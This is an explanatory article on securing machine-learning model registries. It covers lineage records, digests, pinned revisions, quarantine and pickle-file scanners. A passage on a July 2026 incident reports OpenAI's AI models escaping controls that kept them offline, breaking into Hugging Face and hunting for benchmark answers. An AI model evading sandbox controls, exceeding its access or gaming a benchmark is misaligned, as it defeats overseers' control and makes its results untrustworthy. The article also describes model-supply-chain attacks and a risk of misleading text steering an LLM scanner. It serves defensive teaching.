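# Scanning and Lineage Tracking in Secure Model Registries

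## What a model registry does and what it protects against

A model registry is an organisation's controlled store of machine-learning models. It holds each version of each model and records where that version came from and whether staff may use it. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so organisations often download a published one, train it further on their own data and build the result into a product. Systems that handle insurance claims or medical notes then contain files from strangers. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, that nobody can predict what a model may do by reading its weights. Scanning, which examines the files, and lineage tracking, which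 records their history, partly make up for this.

### What a registry stores

The registry in MLflow, an open-source toolkit for machine-learning projects, shows the basic design. Each model has one name, and its versions are numbered from 1. Each version links to the training run that produced it and can have tags, which are labels such as `validation_status:approved`. A team can also define an alias, a name that points to one version and can be moved to another. If an application loads the model through the alias `champion`, the team can switch the application from version 3 to version 4 by moving the alias.

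That convenience creates a security risk, because anyone who can move the alias can change what runs in production, and anyone who can write the tag can mark a version as approved. MLflow's documentation mentions role-based access controls only in connection with a managed service such as Databricks, so installing MLflow does not by itself provide an access-controlled registry. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* gives the example of limiting data scientists to read-only access to production models.

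Organisations differ in what else they record. AWS's *Model inventory management*, a page that Amazon now retains for historical reference, lists training metrics, the model's owner and its approval status. The energy company Equinor, in *Model management with MLflow*, adds the exact version of the training code, the dataset version and the training configuration. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Google's internal catalogue gives every model and dataset version a globally unique identifier and a hash of its contents. They recommend starting with these identifiers and hashes, because they found it hard to add records of origin to existing training workflows.

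A plain file store, such as a shared drive or a cloud bucket, will return `model_final_v2.bin` to anyone with access, whether or not the file passed its tests. A model hub is a public site, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish and download models. Researchers often call these hubs registries too. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) defines a registry as a collaborative hub where teams share models, and *PeaTMOSS* (2024) sorts such sites by who may contribute: open (Hugging Face), gated (PyTorch Hub) and commercial (NVIDIA's NGC catalogue). The difference matters for security because an organisation decides which models are ready in its own registry, while on an open hub a stranger makes that decision.

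An open hub has too many models for anyone to vet by hand. Jiang and colleagues counted over 60,000 models on Hugging Face. In November 2026, security researchers at malspark scanned 3.27 million public model repositories there, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

### The parts of a model

A model is usually a package rather than a single file, and each part is an artefact, meaning any stored file or set of files that the model needs. The weights are the largest part. A configuration file, typically `config.json`, describes the structure the weights fit into, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls it a mandatory blueprint. The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that a language model processes. The chat template, a small script, turns a conversation into the text that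 the model receives. Some packages include their own Python code, and nearly all need outside libraries to run.

An attacker can use a model's other files instead of its weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose `config.json` pointed to the attacker's Python files. Anyone who loaded the model with remote code enabled would have run a credential stealer before the program read any weights. Five hours later the same account published a second model, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. JFrog found no sign of real victims. Protecting only the weights leaves the other files exposed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata that works when the publisher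 has signed only the weights, but fails when the signature covers the whole package and the user verifies it at the time of use.

### An invented insurer

In a hypothetical example, an insurer downloads an open-weight model, P (one whose weights anyone may download). It fine-tunes P (trains it further) on a dataset of past claims, D, to produce its own model, F. To run F on cheaper machines, the insurer then quantises it, using a conversion program to store the weights at lower numerical precision, here 4 bits each. The result is a file, Q, in GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally.

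| Artefact | What it is | Direct inputs | What the insurer should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Open-weight model from a hub | The publisher's data and code, largely unknown to the insurer | Publisher, repository, exact revision, digest |
| D | Claims dataset | The insurer's claims files | Source, version, cleaning steps, digest |
| F | Fine-tuned model | P and D | Digests of P and D, training code, library versions |
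| Q | 4-bit GGUF file | F | Digest of F, conversion program, its version and settings |

Staff will use Q, although most of the information they have concerns P and F. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat quantisation as building a new artefact that needs its own record, but published models seldom have a full one. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could use the published information to rebuild the file byte for byte. None of the 198 recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its floating-point settings, and the GGUF format has no field for it. In a trial on four repositories, the published information alone reproduced none of the files in the most common 4-bit format, but once Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings, they matched seven of eight test files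 exactly. The insurer runs the conversion itself, so it can record the settings, unlike someone who downloads a ready-made GGUF file.

### Digests, signatures and other records

The table relies on digests, which are short values that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's bytes. In practice, any change to a file changes its digest, so an engineer can compare digests to check whether two files are the same. This comparison doesn't show whether the files are safe, because the function computes a digest for any file, including malware.

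A digital signature lets a user check who vouches for a model file. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature from the file's digest, and anyone can check it against the signer's identity, but a publisher can still sign a bad model. When Google announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, it said that users can trust a signed model if nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained it.

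A model's lineage is the set of recorded links from the model to its data, code, software dependencies and parent models. Q's lineage runs back through F to P and D. Usage of the term also varies. Chaudhuri and colleagues use "lineage" for the history of a dataset and the models trained on it, and "provenance" for a wider record that also covers infrastructure and signatures.

Lineage records in an ordinary database are only as trustworthy as the people who can edit them. An attestation is more reliable because it is a signed statement, tied to an artefact's digest, about how someone made or tested the artefact. A reader can therefore see who made each claim and which file it covers. The insurer's training server might sign a statement that it produced F from P and D on a given day, and a test team might sign another reporting F's results. The test team's statement would not cover Q, which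 has a different digest and may behave differently.

The last of these records, the bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of a system's components and their relationships. It is called an SBOM for software and an AIBOM for AI. When someone announces a flaw in a library, the security team can use these lists to find every system that contains that library.

### From download to withdrawal

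A model version passes through six stages: download or build, quarantine, checks, approval, deployment and eventually withdrawal. Each stage has different risks. Sabane and Bissyande list most of the threats below in *AI4DVault*, their design for a secure registry, which they have not yet built.

When the insurer downloads P, the publisher may be an impostor. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes one who copied OpenAI's model card to spread malware. When the insurer builds F, someone may plant false records in the training data, D, or mislabel true ones, and F will learn from them. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that teams often clean, copy and extend datasets without giving them a new version number, which makes it hard to tell later which version of D was used to train F.

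A new artefact belongs in quarantine, isolated from other systems, until someone has checked it, because some files can run code as soon as a program loads them. The best-known example is pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. An engineer who tries a model on her laptop to see whether it is worth checking may already have run an attacker's code. Datasets carry the same risk. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processed uploads for Hugging Face, then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. A company's quarantine machine also opens untrusted files, so it should hold no credentials worth stealing.

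**Checks.** Scanners and tests now examine the package. The most common mistake is probably checking too little of it. If the insurer scans P's files but not the libraries that load them, a vulnerable program can still load a harmless file. Training libraries should be checked too, since a flaw in one can affect every model a team produces with it.

At the approval step, a person or an automatic rule decides from the evidence whether the version may go into use. The danger is a forged record. Publishers write model cards by hand, so an employee in a hurry could name an approved dataset for F instead of the real one. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider a record of origin useful for security only if a trusted, isolated build system creates it at the time of the build and signs it to protect against later changes.

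**Deployment.** Replacing a file can undo all the earlier work. Two of the models that malspark found in November 2026 had a Windows remote-access program hidden at the end of the file, where it did nothing by itself. On 26 November, a template update made the models begin every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The models' names stayed the same, so a company that approved one on 25 November and fetched it by name two days later would have deployed a file that nobody there had examined. The same thing can happen inside a registry if someone moves an alias or overwrites a version.

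Withdrawing a model that turns out to be unsafe does not remove its copies or descendants. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that one scanning company's public database had flagged. The names of 3,757 appeared in code on GitHub, and 136 of the models had a total of 419 fine-tuned descendants. A name in a source file does not prove that anyone loads the model, and the most frequently mentioned model is a test file that Hugging Face publishes. Descendants are counted only if their publishers declare the parent, so the true number is probably higher. One flagged sentiment classifier had 24 fine-tuned descendants. Only four of them had moved to safetensors, a format that holds no executable instructions, and most of the 24 had never been scanned.

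### What scanning finds and what lineage traces

Sabane and Bissyande keep the scanner and the lineage tracker separate in their design, and two mishaps at the insurer show why neither can replace the other.

Suppose first that P comes from its real publisher, with a valid signature and a matching digest, but that a criminal broke into the publisher's systems before the release and added a credential stealer to the loading code. The signature correctly shows that the publisher released exactly these files, and the lineage entry correctly names them as the parent of F. Only examining the files can reveal the stealer before it runs.

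Suppose that P is clean but that, six months after F went into use, the insurer learns that a contractor had altered several hundred records in D to make claims from one repair firm look routine. A file scanner would find nothing wrong with F or Q, because their weights are ordinary numbers in an ordinary format. A behavioural test might expose the fault if the testers happened to ask about that firm. With lineage records, the insurer can trace D to F, F to Q, and D to any other model trained on the same claims. It can then take those models out of service while it finds out what they learned.

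## Bringing a model in: names, fixed revisions and quarantine

For the insurer, P begins as a name on a web page. Intake turns that name into files the company can examine, in five steps:

1. Confirm that the account offering P belongs to P's publisher, which keeps out impostors.
2. Resolve the name to a revision, meaning one fixed state of the repository, so that the files cannot change between the choice and the download.
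3. Download that revision once, into quarantine, so that everyone examines the same files and nobody opens them on an ordinary work machine.
4. Compute a digest for every file, so that any later substitution shows up.
5. Serve users only from the internal copy, so that a change, deletion or takeover on the hub does not reach them.

The order of these steps matters. If an engineer skips the first step, she may compute accurate digests of an impostor's malware. If she loads the model before computing the digests, code in the package may already have altered the files.

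### Confirming the publisher

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text. An insurer might well want it for claims files. The genuine repository is `openai/privacy-filter` (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May HiddenLayer found malware in an imitation, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. Its model card was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The only difference was an instruction to run a script directly. The script first ran harmless code that imitated a training run, then fetched a program that stole browser logins, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

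The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the fake, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked machine-made, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, and the number of people who ran the script is unknown.

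Popularity is not evidence of a model's identity, even when the counts are genuine. A download count shows how often someone fetched the files, and many people can fetch the wrong model, especially when a trending list leads them to it. An account's age is not much better evidence. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign, uncovered by JFrog in November 2026, in which the attackers' accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. On Hugging Face, the attackers used 175 accounts to host 3,501 pages. All the pages appeared on one day, but most of the accounts dated from the year before.

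Attackers also imitate models that users may see little reason to check. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, relays a Pluto Security report on 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. An engineer might download such a model to see whether a new server works. The most popular fake contained no model. If the user had allowed custom code to run, its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses someone else's machine to earn money. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

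The most popular fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but Pluto Security warns that downloads are not infections. By its estimate, the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or less than 20 cents per download, so most of the downloads probably never led to a working miner.

To confirm who publishes P, the engineer should follow the link to the hub from the publisher's own website instead of searching the hub for the model's name. She should then compare the account name, letter by letter, with the one in her request. For Privacy Filter, this would have led her to `openai`, not `Open-OSS`. A publisher's signature, if there is one and the user verifies it, is better evidence than a link. The registry should record the confirmed account so that the next engineer does not have to repeat the search and risk getting it wrong.

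### When an account name changes hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name and the model's name, but even a correct account name can later belong to somebody else. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name, create a model with the old model's name and receive the requests meant for the original.

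If the owner deletes the account, programs that request the model start to fail, and someone will probably investigate. A transfer is more dangerous. Suppose another company buys P's publisher, moves P to its own account and later deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new, so the insurer's programs continue to work and nobody edits them. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same request returns the attacker's files, again without interruption.

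Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue. Both catalogues still offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts, and Google's interface marked them as verified for deployment. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their servers. Deploying the models gave them access to the environments the models ran in. On Google's service, they had limited access from inside a container, which is an isolated compartment on a server. On Azure, they obtained the same permissions as the machine that served the model.

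The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects containing names that anyone could have claimed. These results show that the attack works and many projects are exposed, but not how often criminals use it. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans that block models with missing owners. Someone who claims a free name between scans might still get through, and Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

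The insurer therefore still has to put P through intake when it takes P from a cloud provider's catalogue, because the catalogue may fetch P by name. The insurer should also search its own code for model names that point to the hub. Saraf and Balassiano found such names in default settings, example notebooks and documentation, where a reviewer might not think to look.

### From a name to a revision

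A model repository on Hugging Face uses Git, which records the history of a set of files. Every saved change creates a commit, and Git computes the commit's identifier from the files and their history. A branch is a movable label on a commit. The default branch is usually `main`, and it moves to the new commit whenever the publisher saves a change. A program that downloads a model by name alone gets whichever commit `main` points to at that moment.

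In the invented example, one of the insurer's engineers downloads P on Monday. On Wednesday the publisher corrects a mistake in the chat template. A colleague who asks for P by the same name on Thursday gets a different package (the values here are invented and shortened):

| Item | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Name requested | `publisher/P` | `publisher/P` |
| Commit behind `main` | `3a7e…` | `d15c…` |
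| Digest of the weights | `9c41…` | `9c41…` |
| Digest of the tokenizer | `e07b…` | `e07b…` |
| Digest of the chat template | `52fa…` | `b8d3…` |

The publisher has done nothing wrong and the weights are identical, but the model now receives its text in a different form and may answer differently. If the first engineer runs the safety tests on Monday's package and her colleague deploys Thursday's, the package in use has not been tested. An attacker can make the same sort of change on purpose. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes models whose publisher made their chat templates malicious after upload.

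The remedy is to look up the commit behind `main` once, record its full identifier in the registry and use it in every request. Hugging Face's libraries accept it through the `revision` setting, which Saraf and Balassiano recommend. A tag such as `v1.0` is a weaker choice because the publisher can move it. A commit identifier also gives some protection against a reused account name. If the new owner has copied the old commit exactly, the insurer receives the original files; otherwise, the download fails.

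Without a fixed commit, files can change even during a single download. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws that Zafran Security found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with roughly seven million downloads a month. The library made one request to check whether a repository contained custom code and another to fetch the files it would load. Someone who changed the repository between the two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests, could get code past the check. Zafran thought that the owner of a popular repository could catch some users by making a malicious change and quickly reversing it. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026. A fixed commit prevents this attack because both requests then refer to the same files, but other flaws Zafran found did not depend on timing.

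### One download, and a digest for every file

The machine that downloads P should only copy its files. In many libraries, however, the command that fetches a model also loads it. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026), an attacker could run code on a user's machine through an ordinary loading command, even if the user had switched custom code off. An engineer who followed Hugging Face's advice was therefore still exposed, even when loading the model only to download it.

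Once the files are in quarantine, the same machine computes a digest for each and stores a list of names, sizes and digests. A digest for each file is more useful than one for the whole package because the insurer can see which file has changed, as in the table above. The sizes can also show that a model's weights are missing. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a researcher's account from March, describes an earlier fake whose repository held no weights, only a 10.2 KB file that gave an attacker control of the user's machine.

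That file is far too small to be a usable language model, so a glance at the list would have exposed it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that after three days and 108 downloads, each of the hub's scanners had either found no issue or not yet run. A scan still in the queue provides no evidence, so P should stay in quarantine until every check has finished.

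The insurer should recompute the digests whenever the package moves, for example from quarantine to the registry or from the registry to a server. VPNCentral's *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Could Let Attackers Hijack Machine Learning Model* reports an experiment by Unit 42, Saraf and Balassiano's research group. The researchers replaced a customer's uploaded model about 1.4 seconds after it arrived, before Google's service had read it. The service could have rejected the replacement if it had compared the file with a digest taken before the upload.

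Digests cover only the files in the package. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its instructions from a public website, so the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository. Two people could have downloaded the same revision, with the same digests, and run different programs.

After the checks, users get P only from the internal registry. The insurer can enforce this by blocking its production servers from reaching the hub and pointing its model-loading libraries at the registry. P then stays available even if the publisher deletes it. But corrections no longer arrive automatically, so someone has to watch the publisher's page for fixes and warnings, and each new revision has to go through intake again.

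### Isolating the machines that open uploads

A scanner has to unpack and read files that may be malicious, and a flaw in any program it uses can give an attacker control of the machine. The insurer should plan for that to happen and limit what the attacker would gain.

Hugging Face later confirmed that its July 2026 intrusion began on this kind of machine, in an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The intruder was a group of AI models. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its own models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal security tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a benchmark.

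Stolen credentials got the intruder further, but network restrictions seem to have stopped it in at least one place. *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, a commentary on a personal website, says a list of permitted connections kept the intruder out of the production database.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder could not have published one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also cautions that the early accounts were preliminary and self-reported. A company that had recorded P's digests before July could check for itself by downloading the same revision again and comparing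 the digests.

For its own intake, the insurer can divide the work between two machines. One downloads files, can connect only to the hub and never opens anything. The other opens and scans the files and has no outside connection. The scanning machine should be a virtual machine that the insurer erases after each package. A container offers less protection because it shares the host's operating system, and Pluto Security found that the Qwen2 attacker had later published a script that could break out of a container.

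The scanning machine should hold no standing credentials, meaning passwords or keys that remain valid after the job ends. It needs only a short-lived permission to deliver its report. That report can't be fully trusted, because a file that takes over the scanner can make it declare the package clean. The digests should therefore come from the downloading machine, and something outside the scanning machine should log its behaviour. An attempt to connect to the internet is reason enough to reject P.

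However, a quarantine run that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model is safe. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, and the script that downloaded it suppressed its own error messages. An engineer who ran that script without a network connection would have seen only the imitation training run.

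## Scanning model files that can run code when loaded

Malware that detects a virtual machine can avoid doing anything malicious during a quarantine run. A scanner that reads the file without running it avoids this problem, because the malware has no chance to check its environment. This method works especially well for pickle files, which are also where it is most needed. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PickleBall* that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face are pickle files.

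### How a pickle file builds a model

Pickle saves an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads the object, a small interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions in order. This interpreter is called a stack machine because it keeps intermediate results on a stack, where each instruction can add items to the top or remove them.

The documentation for Python's *pickletools*, a module for examining pickle files, gives a harmless example, the pair of numbers (1, 2). The file contains six instructions:

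| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `PROTO 3` | Notes which version of the format follows | Empty |
| `BININT1 1` | Puts the number 1 on the stack | 1 |
| `BININT1 2` | Puts the number 2 on top of it | 1, 2 |
| `TUPLE2` | Replaces the top two items with a pair | (1, 2) |
| `BINPUT 0` | Remembers the pair in case a later instruction needs it | (1, 2) |
| `STOP` | Returns the pair to the program | Empty |

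A trained model is harder to rebuild than a pair of numbers, so pickle also has instructions that use other Python code. Some import a function or class from an installed library, some call the imported function or class, and others alter an existing object, for example by adding an entry to a dictionary. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. The pickle imports the library's function for reading weights, puts the name of the weights file on the stack and calls the function. The function returns a block of numbers, called a tensor, which goes on the stack, and a later instruction attaches it to the model.

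Pickle itself does not limit which functions a file may import. An attacker can write a file that calls a function to run operating-system commands, and those commands will run with the permissions of whoever loads the model. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) points out that even an import can be dangerous, because Python runs a module's top-level code when importing it.

An engineer may load a pickle without knowing it, because PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, puts pickle inside files ending in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`. Some other formats carry a similar risk. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) lists TensorFlow's SavedModel among the formats that allow code execution by design, along with Keras files when the user turns off the library's safe mode.

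### Reading the instructions without running them

According to a comment in the source code of Python's `pickletools`, the machine that runs pickle instructions has, for the most part, no loops, tests or conditional instructions. A scanner can therefore go through the list of instructions once and note each import, call and change without performing any of them. This is harder with an ordinary program, where the instructions that run may depend on the date, the user or the computer. For a file from an untrusted source, Python's documentation recommends listing the instructions with `pickletools` rather than loading the file to see the object.

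Scanning these files is difficult for two reasons. Each file names every function it imports but does not contain the function's code, so the scanner must already have information about what the function can do. The scanner also has to find the same instructions as the library that will load the model. Many model files are archives with a pickle inside, and the scanner and the library each have their own code for opening them. If the scanner parses a file differently from the library, it may examine the wrong part or fail, while the library loads the file normally.

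CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* describes two malicious models on Hugging Face that the security company ReversingLabs reported in January 2025. The models got past PickleScan, the hub's pickle scanner, because it did not process the files as Python does. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner. The researcher who found them thought someone was testing a method, not attacking users.

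### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, compares the imports in a file with a list of forbidden functions. Such a list produces few false alarms if harmless models rarely need the functions on it, but it can never be complete. When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious files, it missed nine, five of which used functions not on its list.

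Fickling, a scanner from the security company Trail of Bits, permits a short list of functions and flags everything else. Trail of Bits adds a function to the list for machine learning only if the function cannot run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects or start another round of loading. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, the company argues that nobody could list every dangerous import in every Python library. To demonstrate this, it uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face, and the scanners there did not detect it.

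The approach is practical because most popular models use the same few imports. Trail of Bits built the list from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy because the clean files came from the same hub as the files used to build the list, and the company made the malicious ones by injecting payloads into clean files.

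PickleScan combines the two methods, using one list of functions classed as safe and another of functions classed as dangerous. It treats any import on neither list as suspicious, and this middle category is large. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 recent pickle files. About a third (2,998) were labeled "caution", which tells an engineer only that somebody should look at the file.

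All three scanners judge a function mainly by its name, so they have trouble with functions that have both harmless and harmful uses. The standard example is `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. If scanners allow it, an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. But Ultralytics' popular YOLO models for image recognition also use it when they load, so forbidding it flags thousands of harmless models.

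### Learning from instruction counts

SafePickle, which Ohayon and colleagues published in February 2026, calculates what proportion of a file's instructions belongs to each type, and a classifier learns which proportions are typical of malicious files. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. It doesn't use the names of imported functions, so there is no list of functions to keep up to date, but it also can't distinguish a dangerous function from a harmless one when the instructions around them look the same.

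Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.01% for the best version of SafePickle on their own collection, against 62.75% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alerts that were correct. The comparison seems to favour SafePickle, because its score averages the F1 for detecting malware with the higher F1 for recognising harmless files, and PickleScan's does not. SafePickle caught 87.5% of the malicious test files and passed 96.92% of the harmless ones, which gives an F1 of about 82% for detecting malware alone.

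A classifier should also work on files from other sources. When Ohayon and colleagues tested SafePickle on the collection assembled by Kellas and colleagues, it caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged about 39% of the harmless ones. They report an F1 of 81.22%, below the 86.79% for PickleScan in the same table. The collection has roughly three harmless files for every malicious one, so SafePickle's detection and false-positive rates would normally give an F1 of about 59%.

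SafePickle did better on nine files that Ohayon and colleagues built to defeat other scanners' parsing, detecting all nine. It takes less than a millisecond per file. They have released the dataset but not the code, which is proprietary, and they left for future work how well the classifier withstands attempts to deceive it. On this evidence, SafePickle could help an insurer decide which files to examine first, but the insurer should not rely on it alone to admit files.

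### Following what a function is used for

DITTO, from October 2026, attempts to solve both the parsing problem and the `getattr` problem. The user specifies the library function that would normally load the model, or lets DITTO choose one from the file's extension. DITTO starts that function and lets the library find the pickle inside the file, so no separate parser can interpret the file differently from the library. Before the library can act on the pickle, DITTO takes over and works through the instructions itself.

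DITTO carries out the routine steps, such as building a pair. When a step would import, call or alter something outside PyTorch's list of safe functions, DITTO records a placeholder and notes which earlier steps supplied its inputs. It then discards every step that doesn't affect these records. In one malicious model, only two of 258 steps remained: an import of `eval`, which runs text as code, and a call that passed it the attacker's text.

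A large language model (LLM) reads the remaining steps and decides whether they look like rebuilding a model. For a YOLO file, the LLM can recognize that `getattr` fetches the model's own calculation routine and that the file doesn't use the network, the disk or other programs. The output includes the LLM's reasoning and the steps behind it, so a human reviewer can check the verdict.

This design has drawbacks. A scan takes 4.2 seconds on average, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the older tools, and the LLM accounts for nearly all of that time. Qin and colleagues used an LLM on an outside service, but the scanning machine described earlier has no outside connection. The insurer would have to run the LLM internally, which is possible because the default one is open-source. DITTO also relies on the loading library, and a flaw there, like the one Pluto Security disclosed in Transformers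 in June 2026, might let a file attack the scanner. Text inside the file can also reach the LLM. DITTO passed one preliminary test with misleading text, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

### How the scanners performed

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Kellas and colleagues had found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. Comparing these percentages may exaggerate pickle's decline, because the earlier study included old repositories and the later one counted only new ones. New publishers seem to be choosing other formats while many people continue to download the old files.

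Qin and colleagues put together 715 files to see where existing scanners fail. Of these, 685 were pickle files with no valid Hugging Face scan result, and 21 were files Hugging Face had marked "unsafe". They inspected these 706 by hand and found nothing malicious. The other nine were attacks they had built themselves.

For the main comparison, Qin and colleagues made a larger benchmark, PickleBench, with 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It combines the same 715 files with the 336 that Kellas and colleagues had used. Qin and colleagues relabeled one file from malicious to harmless after they ran it in isolation and saw it do nothing wrong. DITTO's figures are averages over three runs on PickleBench.

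| Scanner | Method | Coverage, 715 files | False positives, 715 files | Coverage, PickleBench | False positives, PickleBench | False negatives, PickleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 69.8% | 4.2% | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Mixture | 97.5% | 25.4% | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 98.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Context | – | – | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

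Coverage is the share of files that a scanner manages to analyse. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious files it passes. Qin and colleagues calculate both error rates only from the files that a scanner analysed.

The false-negative rates exclude files that a scanner failed to analyse, which makes the older scanners look safer than they were. All three failed to open the same seven of the nine attacks that Qin and colleagues had built, and PickleBench contains all seven. PickleScan therefore raised an alert for at most 85 of the 92 malicious files, despite its false-negative rate of 0%. ModelScan's 8.4% corresponds to seven files that it analysed and passed, but it also failed to analyse about nine others, so it gave no warning for about 16 of the 92, or 17%.

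Fickling had a false-positive rate of 99.6% in one test but passed 99% of clean files in Trail of Bits' test, probably because the tests used different lists of permitted Python objects. Qin and colleagues attribute the false alarms to Fickling's default list, which permits only a few basic objects. Trail of Bits tested Fickling's longer list for machine learning, which users have to switch on.

Results for the other scanners vary just as much. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged 16 of their 252 harmless files, or 6.3%. When Ohayon and colleagues ran it on almost the same collection and counted any reported issue as an alert, it flagged every harmless file. PickleScan flagged about 7% of the harmless files in that collection and every harmless file in the collection Ohayon and colleagues gathered themselves. A false-positive rate depends on the scanner's version and settings,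 how the tester reads its output, and the files tested. The insurer should test a scanner on the kinds of models it downloads before planning work around a published rate.

The same caution applies to DITTO. Its own authors reported the result, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. About two-thirds of PickleBench consists of files that DITTO's authors had used to diagnose the failures of older scanners, so DITTO had an advantage on them. Ninety-two malicious files is also a small number. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, a scanner that missed 3% of such attacks would have about a 6% chance of catching all 92.

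DITTO's accuracy also depends on which LLM it uses. It missed 24 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default LLM, but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The missed files were demonstrations that ran a harmless command, which GPT-4.1-nano seems to have classified as acceptable. A company should therefore rerun the tests whenever it changes the LLM or the provider updates it.

DITTO's false alarms are easier to deal with because each comes with its evidence. Qin and colleagues examined all 20 from the three runs. In seven, the LLM described the steps as harmless but still labeled the file malicious. In the other 13, there was too little information to be sure, and the LLM labeled the file malicious as a precaution.

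### One malicious file in a thousand

Suppose the insurer scans 1,000 pickle files, exactly one of which is malicious. At its rates on the 715 files, PickleScan would leave 2.5% of them, or 25 files, unscanned. If the malicious file is among the 975 it scans, the other 974 are harmless, and PickleScan flags 25.4% of those, or about 247. It also flags the malicious file, which brings the total to about 248 alerts. Any one alert therefore has about a 1 in 248 chance, or 0.4%, of being correct.

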